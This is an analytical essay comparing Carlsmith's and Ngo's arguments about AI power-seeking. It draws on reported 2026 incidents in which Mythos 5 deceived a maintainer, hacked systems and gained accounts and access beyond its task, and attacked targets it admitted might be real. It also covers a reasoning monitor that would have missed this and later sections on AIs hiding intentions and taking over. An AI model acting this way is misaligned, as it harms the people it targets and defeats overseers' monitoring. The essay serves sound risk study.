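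UK AISI replayed its security incident in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found that telling the model the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the rate of attacks. The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other developers gave similar results.

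In a replay, the model is right to think that nobody will get hurt. But Mythos 5 had reasoned in much the same way during the original incident, when its targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

### Recklessness and power-seeking

Carlsmith defines a warning shot as a case where people notice and correct misaligned power-seeking by a comparatively weak but strategically aware system.

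Anthropic attributes its incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no sign that they had any goal beyond their assigned task. The behaviour can still be power-seeking, since the grid controller that hacks other computers to help town A also has no goal beyond its job. Mythos 5 acquired accounts, login details and access to a database because they helped with its task. It lied to people and gained unauthorised access to resources, both of which are among Carlsmith's examples of worrying behaviour.

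There is less evidence that the models wanted to keep what they gained. In the closest case, from the UK test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four incidents, and no attempt to hide evidence.

Whether the behaviour was misaligned in Carlsmith's sense depends on why the models did it. A model that sincerely believed it was attacking a simulation would have made a factual mistake rather than shown a problem with its objectives. This explanation fits Opus 4.7 better, since it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. It fits Mythos 5 poorly, because that model carried on even when it acknowledged that the target might be real.

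The UK test's design partly excuses Mythos 5. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules. But in other runs it had the instructions it needed and still went outside the exercise.

Strategic awareness is harder to judge. Mythos 5 understood that money, accounts and a maintainer's trust would help it, but a strategically aware system must also be reasonably good at predicting the real effects of gaining power. During the incidents, Mythos 5 either couldn't keep track of whether it was acting on the real world or didn't try very hard to.

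The record on correction is also mixed. Carlsmith's example of an easy correction is a laboratory that notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts the AI down. UK AISI came fairly close to this when it stopped the runs within an hour of a security alert, though the behaviour had started three days earlier. At Anthropic, Mythos 5 went looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, and nobody intervened. The repository's operators removed the model's malicious software within an hour, but the run continued until it timed out, when the model was preparing more. The fourth incident happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

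On balance, the two Mythos 5 incidents are warning shots, although neither fits the definition perfectly. They are good evidence that a model can deceive people and break into their systems while pursuing an ordinary task, but much weaker evidence that models have ambitions of their own. The Opus 4.7 incident looks more like a serious mistake about what the exercise allowed.

### Escapes, accidents and open doors

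Carlsmith would rather alignment failures happen before deployment, when developers have more control and may be deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. But a capable system could break out of its test environment, or find some other way to influence the world, without anyone having chosen to deploy it, which he calls "unintentional deployment".

The 2026 incidents fit the label "unintentional deployment" to different degrees. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, complained in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people were lumping different failures together. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, which makes theirs the clearest case. Tests by Anthropic and Meta were connected to the internet by accident, so those models didn't have to break out, but they still gained influence that nobody meant to give them.

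UK AISI had opened the connection on purpose so that agents could download tools, which makes it hard to call this an escape or even an accidental deployment. But AISI hadn't anticipated that agents would use the connection to target people. Martin thought the common failure was that nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran.

It is also unclear whether the UK case happened "before deployment". The version that misbehaved was being tested with its safeguards off, but trusted partners had already had access to Mythos 5 for more than six weeks. Carlsmith's distinction works best if developers finish testing a model before anyone relies on it.

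Carlsmith is more worried about systems that people choose to deploy. But a system too obviously dangerous for anyone to want could still escape, and his premise 3 doesn't cover that case. This is another reason his overall probability is a lower bound. Ngo doesn't need to treat escapes as an exception, because he can count them under premise 4 as one way for AIs to gain control.

### Garfinkel's optimism and Carlsmith's doubts

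Warnings like these could be reassuring if progress is gradual. Carlsmith quotes the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that people should then notice a real problem well before it became catastrophic. They would have time to work on solutions, and hopefully wouldn't "plough ahead creating systems that keep failing in this horrible, confusing way". Garfinkel said there had been no examples yet. The 2026 incidents are examples, and they came while the damage was still small, as he had predicted.

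Carlsmith thinks it would be too optimistic to rely on warning shots, partly because recognising a problem doesn't solve it. For instance, if developers penalise an AI for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect, which would improve its behaviour without changing its objectives.

Anthropic searched its training data for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic suspects that the improvement came from changes to its training, including more alignment exercises.

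This could be real progress, or partly the superficial kind that worries Carlsmith. In its replays, UK AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving better when they recognise a test. The remaining 30 percent is just as hard to interpret. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated, so they might have held back in a real system.

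Carlsmith also expects warnings to become rarer as AIs become more capable, whether or not they become better aligned. A more capable AI can better predict which of its attempts to gain power people would catch. If it stops making those attempts, developers may conclude that they have solved the problem, or that earlier models misbehaved only because they weren't clever enough. Carlsmith adds that there might be hardly any period of open misbehaviour, because an AI may learn how to avoid getting caught at about the same time as it comes to understand the advantages of power.

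There was no general sign of this by late 2026. In July, UK AISI reported that every model in its analysis had tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests at least some of the time, with no clear trend as models became more capable. It concluded that training details mattered as well as capability. In September, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models (*Updates on AISI's work*).

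But people can miss warnings even when a model isn't hiding anything. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

Some developers may carry on even if everyone sees the warnings, because of overconfidence, profit and competition. Carlsmith compares this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, senior government officials began paying attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse in 2021. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, partly because harm from AI could be easier to trace to whoever caused it.

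The developers and testers responded to the 2026 incidents mainly by tightening security and improving monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's response. But Anthropic already had two newer models in production by the time it published its full analysis in September.

Garfinkel's argument also depends on what "gradual" means. If the length of the tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found, it will grow about tenfold in a year. That growth could be smooth and still leave researchers very little time to learn from one generation of models before the next arrives.

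### Ngo on misbehaviour in weaker systems

Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* makes the same basic point twice in its chapter on control, though without the term "warning shot". In discussing transparency, meaning how well people can understand and predict an AI, he says it helps to be able to study different versions of it over time. If AIs slightly less intelligent than humans keep trying to deceive their supervisors, he writes, that is "pretty clear evidence" that more intelligent ones will do so as well.

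He adds that this evidence is limited because observers can't detect an unsafe plan this way until it affects what the AI does. If every AI that realises it could betray people also realises that it would fail, there may be no visible warning until one expects to succeed. Carlsmith similarly worries that the period of open misbehaviour might be very short.

Mythos 5's deception of the maintainer is some evidence of the kind Ngo describes, although it deceived a stranger and not its supervisor. It also shows that at least one model in 2026 didn't wait until it was sure to succeed, which is mildly reassuring about the silent scenario. But a model that cares only about finishing its current exercise has little reason to wait. An AI with the large-scale goals in Ngo's premise 2 would gain much more from patience, so the absence of patient deception in these incidents is only weak evidence about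 whether such an AI would hide its intentions.

Ngo also thinks people will find it much easier to agree on how to deal with superintelligence if AI takes decades to pass human level than if it takes weeks or months, especially if weaker systems misbehave in ways that would clearly be catastrophic coming from stronger ones. The UK incident arguably meets that standard, since a superintelligence willing to deceive and attack anyone who stood between it and a finished task could do enormous damage, even if the task was trivial. But agreement depends on people finding the danger clear, and those who regard the incident as a badly designed test won't.

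### How one warning affects two premises

Neither argument has a premise about warning shots. Ngo's two passages on them are part of his case for premise 4, that AIs will gain control. Carlsmith discusses them in his chapter on correction, which asks whether people can stop AIs that have started to seek power. When he assigns probabilities, he treats warning shots as a reason to doubt his own premise 4. He expects a good number of them before any power-seeking causes a trillion dollars of damage, so premise 4 would be true only if people failed to respond to them adequately.

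A warning shot can also make Carlsmith's premise 3 more likely, since it suggests that current methods don't reliably produce safe systems. The same incident may raise the probability of one premise and lower that of the next. The starting figures below are Carlsmith's, and the rest are illustrative.

| Situation | C3: safe systems much harder to build | C4, given C1 to C3: high-impact power-seeking | C3 × C4 |
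|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 40% | 65% | 26% |
| An incident happens and people heed it | 60% | 45% | 27% |
| An incident happens and people ignore it | 60% | 80% | 48% |

If people heed the warning, the combined probability rises by only one percentage point, even though both estimates have changed by 20. Someone who looked only at the total could miss that they had become more worried about the technical problem and more hopeful about the response.

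If people ignore the warning, the probability of premise 4 should rise above 65 percent, because Carlsmith's original figure already included some chance that they would respond well. In this example, people's reaction matters much more than the incident itself.

Raising premise 3 from 40 to 60 percent is a large change for one incident to justify. The odds go from 2:3 to 3:2, so the incident has to be 2.25 times as likely if premise 3 is true as if it is false. A hacking test with no safeguards and a live internet connection might produce attacks in either case. The follow-up experiments, in which Mythos 5 attacked despite acknowledging possible harm, are stronger evidence for premise 3 than the incident alone. The lower rates in newer models count against premise 3, to the extent that they reflect better alignment.

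Ngo gives no probabilities to update, but the same incident would affect his argument in a similar way. It would make misaligned goals more likely (his premise 3), and a good response to it would make AIs less likely to gain control (his premise 4). If warning shots led to a concerted and successful effort to prevent catastrophe, Carlsmith's premise 4 would become less likely, but Ngo's claim could still be true because it sets such efforts aside.

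## A trillion dollars of damage: correction and loss of control

Suppose misaligned AIs have done more than $1 trillion of damage by stealing money, seizing infrastructure and manipulating people on a large scale. Flaws in their objectives led them to seek power that nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith sets the threshold for his premise 4 at about $1 trillion in 2021 dollars. For comparison, he cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion, the Chernobyl nuclear disaster about $770 billion, and Covid-19 about $16 trillion in the United States alone.

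The AIs have therefore done about as much damage as six Katrinas, but only a sixteenth of what the pandemic cost one country. People have kept governing themselves through worse disasters. This one is different because AIs that wanted power would work against anyone who tried to stop them. Nuclear contamination is also hard to clean up, but as Carlsmith points out, it isn't trying to spread or to avoid the clean-up.

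The trillion dollars is the total damage from all misaligned power-seeking. One AI might do all the damage in a week, or ten thousand AIs might each do $100 million of it over several years. Premise 4 would be true either way, but the sudden damage would probably frighten governments far more than smaller losses spread over years.

### From damage to disempowerment

For Carlsmith's argument to reach its conclusion, some of this power-seeking must keep growing until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (premise 5), and that loss must count as an existential catastrophe (premise 6). Carlsmith gives premise 4 a probability of 65 percent and premise 5 a probability of 40 percent. If his first three premises hold, his figures imply three possible outcomes by 2070:

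| Outcome, given C1 to C3 | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking never does damage on this scale | 1 − 0.65 | 35% |
| It does, but people keep or regain control | 0.65 × 0.60 | 39% |
| It does, and nearly everyone permanently loses control | 0.65 × 0.40 | 26% |

A disaster followed by recovery is the most likely of the three outcomes, by a small margin. In that outcome, premise 4 holds but premise 5 does not, because correction works at the last point where it can.

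The gap exists because an AI that seeks power may not get it. Its success depends on its opponents' strength as well as its own abilities, and Carlsmith expects those opponents to have much better defences than people had in 2021, including their own AI. An AI that can hack well by today's standards would have to beat the security of its own time. An AI that outperforms the best individual workers might still lose to a large organisation with the best technology. If it wanted more computing power, it might need chip factories, which cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. It might also have to compete with other misaligned AIs, though they could cooperate instead.

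The AI would have some advantages. Copies of one system might share information and coordinate far better than any group of people. If the AI had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, removing every copy could be extremely difficult.

A trillion dollars of damage would give people an overwhelming reason to act. But it would also mean that they had failed to respond well enough to earlier warning shots, in a world where safe systems were much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones. Readers who judge premise 5 by imagining today's governments suddenly facing a trillion-dollar attack leave out that history, and will probably be too optimistic. Carlsmith thinks things would look "dire" by then, though he still gives people better than even odds of keeping control.

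### Recovering from a disaster

Carlsmith thinks it plausible that AI failures will get steadily worse while people still contain each one. Containing these failures could also change the conditions that produced them. Companies might recall products, legislators might pass new laws, and developers might adopt stricter standards. A frightening enough failure could lead to a worldwide ban on some kinds of automated system, even if such a ban had seemed impossible before. Carlsmith calls these effects corrective feedback loops.

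Carlsmith offers several precedents, cautioning that they reflect his impression of the history. Nuclear accidents helped to greatly reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States. Nuclear weapons had spread less by 2021 than he would have expected in 1950. People have avoided human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering mainly for ethical reasons rather than technical ones. He adds in a footnote that armies seem to have used chemical weapons less in combat in the Second World War than in the First.

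These examples show that people sometimes give up a technology despite apparent incentives to pursue it. But some of these technologies were fairly easy to give up. A country that stops building reactors can burn gas, and hardly anyone stood to make a fortune from cloning people. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison because they bring real power, though building them takes rare materials and large facilities that inspectors can look for. By the time AI had done a trillion dollars of damage, companies and armies might depend on it so heavily that banning it would seem disastrous too.

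Climate change, Carlsmith's main example of warnings that weren't enough, is closer to AI in that respect. A strong reaction can also be unwise. Carlsmith thinks the retreat from nuclear power plausibly did more harm than good.

### How correction could fail

Rapid progress is the most obvious threat to correction. "Take-off" is the transition from one level of frontier AI to a much more capable and dangerous one. If it happens very quickly, perhaps because AI is doing most of the research, people have little time to learn from one failure before they face the next. Carlsmith adds that speed makes a lead more valuable. A six-month lead over rivals gives a developer, or a misaligned AI, a modest advantage when progress is slow, but an enormous one if those six months bring a decade's worth of progress.

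Even with plenty of time, people might find only solutions that are expensive or make an AI less capable. Researchers sometimes call the added expense or lost capability an "alignment tax". Suppose that a safe AI is 20 percent worse at finding weaknesses in computer networks. A careful company that uses it will lose business to a careless one that doesn't. Everyone will also depend on people using safe AI to defend those networks, and their AI will be worse at finding weaknesses than the unsafe AIs attacking them.

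Some failures might also stay hidden. An AI with long-term objectives could behave well for years after deployment because seeking power openly wasn't yet worth the risk. Carlsmith suggests that other misaligned AIs might change this by disrupting civilisation so badly that cooperating was no longer in the AI's interest. AIs that had seemed trustworthy could then turn against people too during the trillion-dollar disaster, which would leave anyone who had planned to use them to fight the others in serious trouble.

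Each of these problems gets worse as more people and organisations become involved, because a safety method protects everyone only if even the least careful developers adopt it. Carlsmith is pessimistic about international coordination. He also doubts that those who take the risks will bear enough of the harm, especially as the largest losses would fall on the long-term future. Fines and lawsuits can make a company pay for a ruined power grid, but people living centuries from now can't sue it today.

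For these reasons he thinks a lasting recovery would probably require progress on at least one of the causes: the difficulty of building safe systems, the incentives to use unsafe ones, or the number of people able to take the risk. Shutting down the AIs responsible for one attack would leave all of these unchanged.

### Ngo's premise 4

Ngo's argument has no trillion-dollar stage. His premise 4 goes straight from the development of misaligned, superintelligent agents to their gaining control of humanity's future. He doesn't think control follows automatically, as his example of the modern human in the Stone Age shows.

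In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo begins with a general argument on each side. Greater intelligence brings power through large-scale coordination and new technology. Both helped humans take control of the world and contributed to later shifts in power such as the industrial revolution. If misaligned AIs are much better at both than humans and aligned AIs put together, we should expect them to develop more technology and gather more resources, unless people constrain them tightly or they can't coordinate with each other.

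On the other side, taking over the world is very hard. Ngo thinks people in power can generally be relied on to act when they see their position eroding. They will also find the problem easier to think about once it is concrete, so they may find solutions that nobody thought of in advance. This response is the closest he comes to Carlsmith's corrective feedback loops, but it doesn't require a disaster, since a government might act just because AI-run companies were gaining influence.

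Which side wins, in his view, depends on constrained deployment and three other factors: speed, transparency and human coordination.

Ngo asks how quickly AI will go from human-level intelligence to superintelligence. Game-playing systems such as AlphaGo took a long time to develop but then went quickly from top amateur level to superhuman play, which is some evidence for a short transition. He thinks the most important question in the long run is what happens when AIs do nearly all AI research. If an AI's intelligence increases by some amount, does the best successor it can build improve by more or less than that amount?

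An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an AI gains 10 points on some scale of intelligence, and each gain allows another 1.5 times as large in the next generation. The gains are then 10, 15, 22.5 and so on, growing without limit. If each gain is instead half the size of the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20.

Ngo finds the case for growing gains strong. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human ancestors kept getting much smarter without needing exponentially more evolution. An AI could also use its discoveries to build itself a larger or faster brain, which humans could not do with discoveries like agriculture and science. But Ngo is much less sure when the acceleration will come. It might make little difference until AIs are already superintelligent, in which case the transition from human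 level to superintelligence could still be slow.

If people could tell that an AI was planning to betray them, they could shut it down first. Ngo describes three ways to make AIs easier to understand: building tools to examine their inner workings, rewarding them for explaining their reasoning or behaving predictably, and designing them to be understandable from the start. Researchers can measure and alter every part of an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. But the networks may change so quickly that past research becomes obsolete, and rewards for openness might encourage deception. Ngo strongly suspects that designs chosen for transparency will perform worse than more opaque ones. Carlsmith calls such a loss of performance an alignment tax.

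Ngo thinks AI will be even harder to coordinate on than global warming in one way, because it is hard to predict future dangers from how present systems behave. Coordination would be easier if only a few developers were in the lead.

Most of this could equally well appear in Carlsmith's chapter on correction. What differs is where each argument puts it, as four possible futures show. In all of them, people have built misaligned, superintelligent agents that also count as APS systems:

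| What happens | C4: high-impact power-seeking | C5: permanent disempowerment | N4: AIs gain control |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs do $50 billion of damage, and people fix the problem | False | False | False |
| AIs do $3 trillion of damage, and people then regain control for good | True | False | False |
| AIs do $3 trillion of damage, and the response fails | True | True | True |
| AIs behave perfectly for ten years, then take over in a week | True | True | True |

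Carlsmith's premises distinguish a $50 billion scandal from a $3 trillion catastrophe that people barely survive, while Ngo's premise does not. The distinction is useful to anyone deciding how to prepare, because preventing a disaster and recovering from one require different plans. It is least useful in the last row, where AIs hide their intentions until they are sure to win. The damage and the takeover then happen together, so people have no time to respond in between.

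Ngo's wording also makes it unclear how much correction premise 4 should take into account. His overall claim concerns what happens "without a concerted effort to prevent it", yet human coordination is one of the factors he says will decide whether people stay in control. Presumably a few product recalls count as ordinary behaviour and a worldwide treaty as a concerted effort, but a dozen national laws passed in a panic could count as either. Carlsmith avoids this difficulty because his probabilities cover every response, however large.

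### One AI or many, a jump or a climb

Neither argument depends on the common picture of AI takeover, in which one machine suddenly becomes far cleverer than everyone else and seizes the world. Carlsmith notes that no single human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have still lost out to humans as a group. People could lose power in the same way to many AIs that compete with each other. He thinks the human position would be "tenuous" if nearly all the most capable APS systems were seeking power in misaligned ways while driving most scientific and economic growth.

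Ngo describes both kinds of disaster. In one, drawn from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, AIs gain influence within existing economic and political systems by taking over companies and institutions, or by being put in charge of them. No single AI takes control. Eventually society depends so much on AIs that it couldn't recover if many failed at once, and the AIs no longer have a reason to obey human laws. Large companies already gather power in ways that many people dislike, but their human staff put some pressure on them to respect human values, and groups of AIs wouldn't face that pressure.

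In the other kind, which Ngo takes from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, a single AI gains a decisive advantage through technological breakthroughs, perhaps in biotechnology or nanotechnology. This version does require AI development to be fast enough for one system to get far ahead of its rivals. Ngo's premise can be true even if this version is wrong, because Christiano's version would also leave AIs in control.

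Speed and suddenness are also different things. Carlsmith separates five ideas that people often run together:

- **Fast take-off:** AI gets from a lower level to a much more dangerous one very quickly.
- **Discontinuous take-off:** it does so much faster than past trends would have predicted.
- **Concentrated take-off:** one actor, possibly an AI, ends up far ahead of everyone else.
- **Intelligence explosion:** AI improves AI in a loop that produces explosive growth, at least for a time.
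- **Recursive self-improvement:** a particular AI repeatedly improves itself.

He thinks each can make an important difference, but he doesn't assume any of them. Progress could be fast and still follow a smooth trend, with several companies remaining at the same level throughout. Ngo gives three arguments against a sudden jump: many competing researchers will already have made the easy improvements, computing power grows fairly steadily, and most past technologies improved gradually, as chess programs did over decades. He notes that all three are compatible with continuously accelerating progress.

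Even so, how much correction is possible depends heavily on speed, and some forecasts have become much shorter. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and has called for a pause. Mowshowitz adds that many people are sceptical. If Christiano is right, the long series of worsening but containable failures that Carlsmith found plausible would have to happen in less than a year.

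### Anthropic's delay

In late 2026, companies and governments began to respond to that possibility. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment projects.

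Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the decision, so it isn't correction in Carlsmith's strict sense, which begins when somebody notices an AI seeking power. It is better evidence about whether a leading developer will make a sacrifice for safety before a disaster forces it to. Lotz quotes him as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

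Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and was moving to the next stage of its usual cycle. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including transferring staff.

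The delay may also do very little to slow dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, in which the delay postpones these capabilities by a median of only two or three days. The group thought this estimate was slightly too low. The effect is small partly because the company's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

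The group had more hope for another of Anthropic's measures, a 14-day wait before the company uses each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. Amodei wants legislation to require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The modelled effects are larger because the wait would apply again with every new model:

| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
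|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the wait applies throughout take-off. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's take-off model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research would continue with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly worse. Their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's, since both analyses would share any mistake in the model.

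Whether a few months would be enough depends on how hard alignment is. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei as saying that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, and by their estimate his own proposal falls well short of that. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead over China, so countries would have to slow down together. Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

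Ngo and Carlsmith both describe this problem of many actors. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies also wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They said the technical and governance tools for slowing everyone down did not yet exist, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

### The Manchester Compact

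Britain has proposed an agreement that might help. On the day Amodei published his essay, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to accept that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. The compact would have four parts:

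- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first part requires alignment, transparency and correction together, and it is unclear whether anyone can deliver all three. Britain's AI Security Institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute also has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI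 Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

Burnham's proposal is a mild example of Ngo's point that people in power will act to stay in power. He said elected governments must shape AI's future, and made the proposal before AI had done anything close to a trillion dollars of damage. Other signs of coordination include a US hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But a hotline helps governments learn about a failure without obliging them to fix it, and the compact is still only a proposal.

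These early responses are a reason to be slightly more hopeful about correction, mainly because they came before a catastrophe. They matter more for Carlsmith's premise 4, which is about whether people will prevent a major disaster, than for his premise 5, which is about what they will do after one. Carlsmith expects that a serious enough disaster would make much stronger measures politically possible, so weak agreements in 2026 don't rule out strong ones later, though the strong ones would have to come quickly enough to work.

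## Power given away, power shared and benign successors: outcomes the arguments count differently

AIs could run the world because people gave them the power to. They could also take some power and leave people the rest, or take all of it and build a good future. Ngo and Carlsmith wrote mainly about AIs that seek power against people's wishes and use it badly, so their arguments either omit these outcomes or count them differently.

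### Power that AIs never sought

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo gives three ways in which AIs might gain too much power over people:

- They pursue power because it helps them achieve other goals.
- They pursue power for its own sake.
- They gain power without aiming for it, for example because people gave it to them.

An AI that pursues power for either reason is "influence-seeking", a term Ngo takes from Paul Christiano. He largely leaves out power that an AI gains without seeking it, because he is writing about the danger from what AIs do intentionally. People might hand over such power without knowing it, and the trading program that accumulates money without understanding what money does would also be an example of unsought power.

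Carlsmith similarly excludes from his estimate catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong people, or in which misaligned AIs do fatal harm without seeking power. But an AI can seek power without force. His examples include making people more reliant on the AI, and he notes that an AI might gain power mainly by selling valuable goods and services.

Suppose a government puts an AI in charge of collecting taxes because it does the job well. Neither argument covers this case if the AI never aimed for more influence. Both cover it if the AI did the job well so that the government would trust it with the army next, although the two cases could look identical for years.

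### Christiano's whimper and bang

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a slow failure, which he calls "going out with a whimper", and a more violent one. In the slow failure, machine learning becomes extremely good at reaching goals that people can measure but helps much less with goals they can't. For instance, an automated police force meant to reduce complaints and make citizens feel safe might eventually do so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. Companies pursue profit by manipulating customers, and investors who want to do good end up with advisers who make them think they have done it.

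People correct these problems for a while, until the system becomes too complex for them to understand and fix. Many sense that something is wrong, but they may never agree that it is. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

In "going out with a bang", training produces AIs that seek influence. They score well because performing well helps them gain it, and at first they look useful and harmless. Once society depends on them too heavily to recover from a breakdown, a war or cyberattack might set off a chain of failures. People could also lose control quietly, with military leaders giving an order and finding that their automated forces ignore it.

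Ngo counts these failures differently. The bang matches the scenario he gives for premise 4 in which AIs gain influence within existing institutions. The conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles* groups the whimper with structural changes such as shifts in the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. Ngo wrote that he would give arguments about such changes little credence until people had explored them much more thoroughly.

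Christiano sees no clear line between an AI whose measure of success has broken down and one that isn't pursuing that measure at all. Carlsmith's argument may cover part of Christiano's "whimper" scenario. If the police AI plans to deceive the officials who monitor it, and its designers never intended this, it is seeking power in Carlsmith's sense.

### Losing control with obedient AIs

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, supplied the kind of detailed study Ngo had found missing. They argue that humanity could permanently lose power without any coordinated power-seeking by AIs, and that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough to prevent this.

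They start by asking why economies and states serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that the systems need people. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to paying for labour. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive, and soldiers can refuse an order to attack their neighbours. If AIs do the work, generate the taxable profits and replace the soldiers, people lose those protections.

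Competition pushes everyone in this direction. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure. Trying to fix one system can also weaken another. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have enough to live on but rely on a government that no longer needs them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may stay rich while their share of economic power shrinks. Suppose people own assets worth 90 that grow by 3 percent a year, while AIs control assets worth 10 that grow by 30 percent. After 20 years, people have about 163 and AIs about 1,900. People are 80 percent richer, but their share of the total has fallen from 90 percent to about 8 percent. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy until people struggle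 to meet basic needs.

If AIs did all this while faithfully following their operators' instructions, Ngo's premise 3 and Carlsmith's premise 4 would both be false, but people would still lose control. Carlsmith considered a related worry from the researcher Andrew Critch, who thought the field should focus on interactions among many people and many AIs rather than on aligning AIs with their designers. Carlsmith disagreed, and said he would feel "substantially better" if people solved the narrower problem of aligning AIs with their designers.

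### Would the owners lose power too?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who commented on Carlsmith's report, thinks the most convincing versions of the story either need misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in charge. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) accepts that people will stop earning wages but argues that, by default, humans will still own the companies and computers. In the example above, people's share falls only because AIs control the fastest-growing assets, so it would not fall if people owned those assets too.

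Davidson takes the concentration of power seriously because most people might own very little. But he can't see how the process would then disempower the leaders of the United States and China and the heads of AI companies. If alignment worked, truthful AI advisers could warn these people, who would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

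David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, gives a historical reason to doubt that ownership is enough. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. So owning the old sources of wealth doesn't guarantee a share of the new ones. But other people overtook the aristocrats, so this example is better evidence that power can change hands among humans than that all humans could lose it.

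Davidson finds one version more plausible than he had expected. In it, AIs don't seek power but aren't quite honest or loyal either. Hundreds of companies compete to sell them, customers prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the risks, and people adopt beliefs that excuse letting AIs spend resources on worthless projects. He doubts that this state would last, because millions of AIs would be working on alignment. They would probably either fix the problem or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, in which case the danger would again be power-seeking AI.

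Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse. In the scenario, society slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it. They may react before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it.

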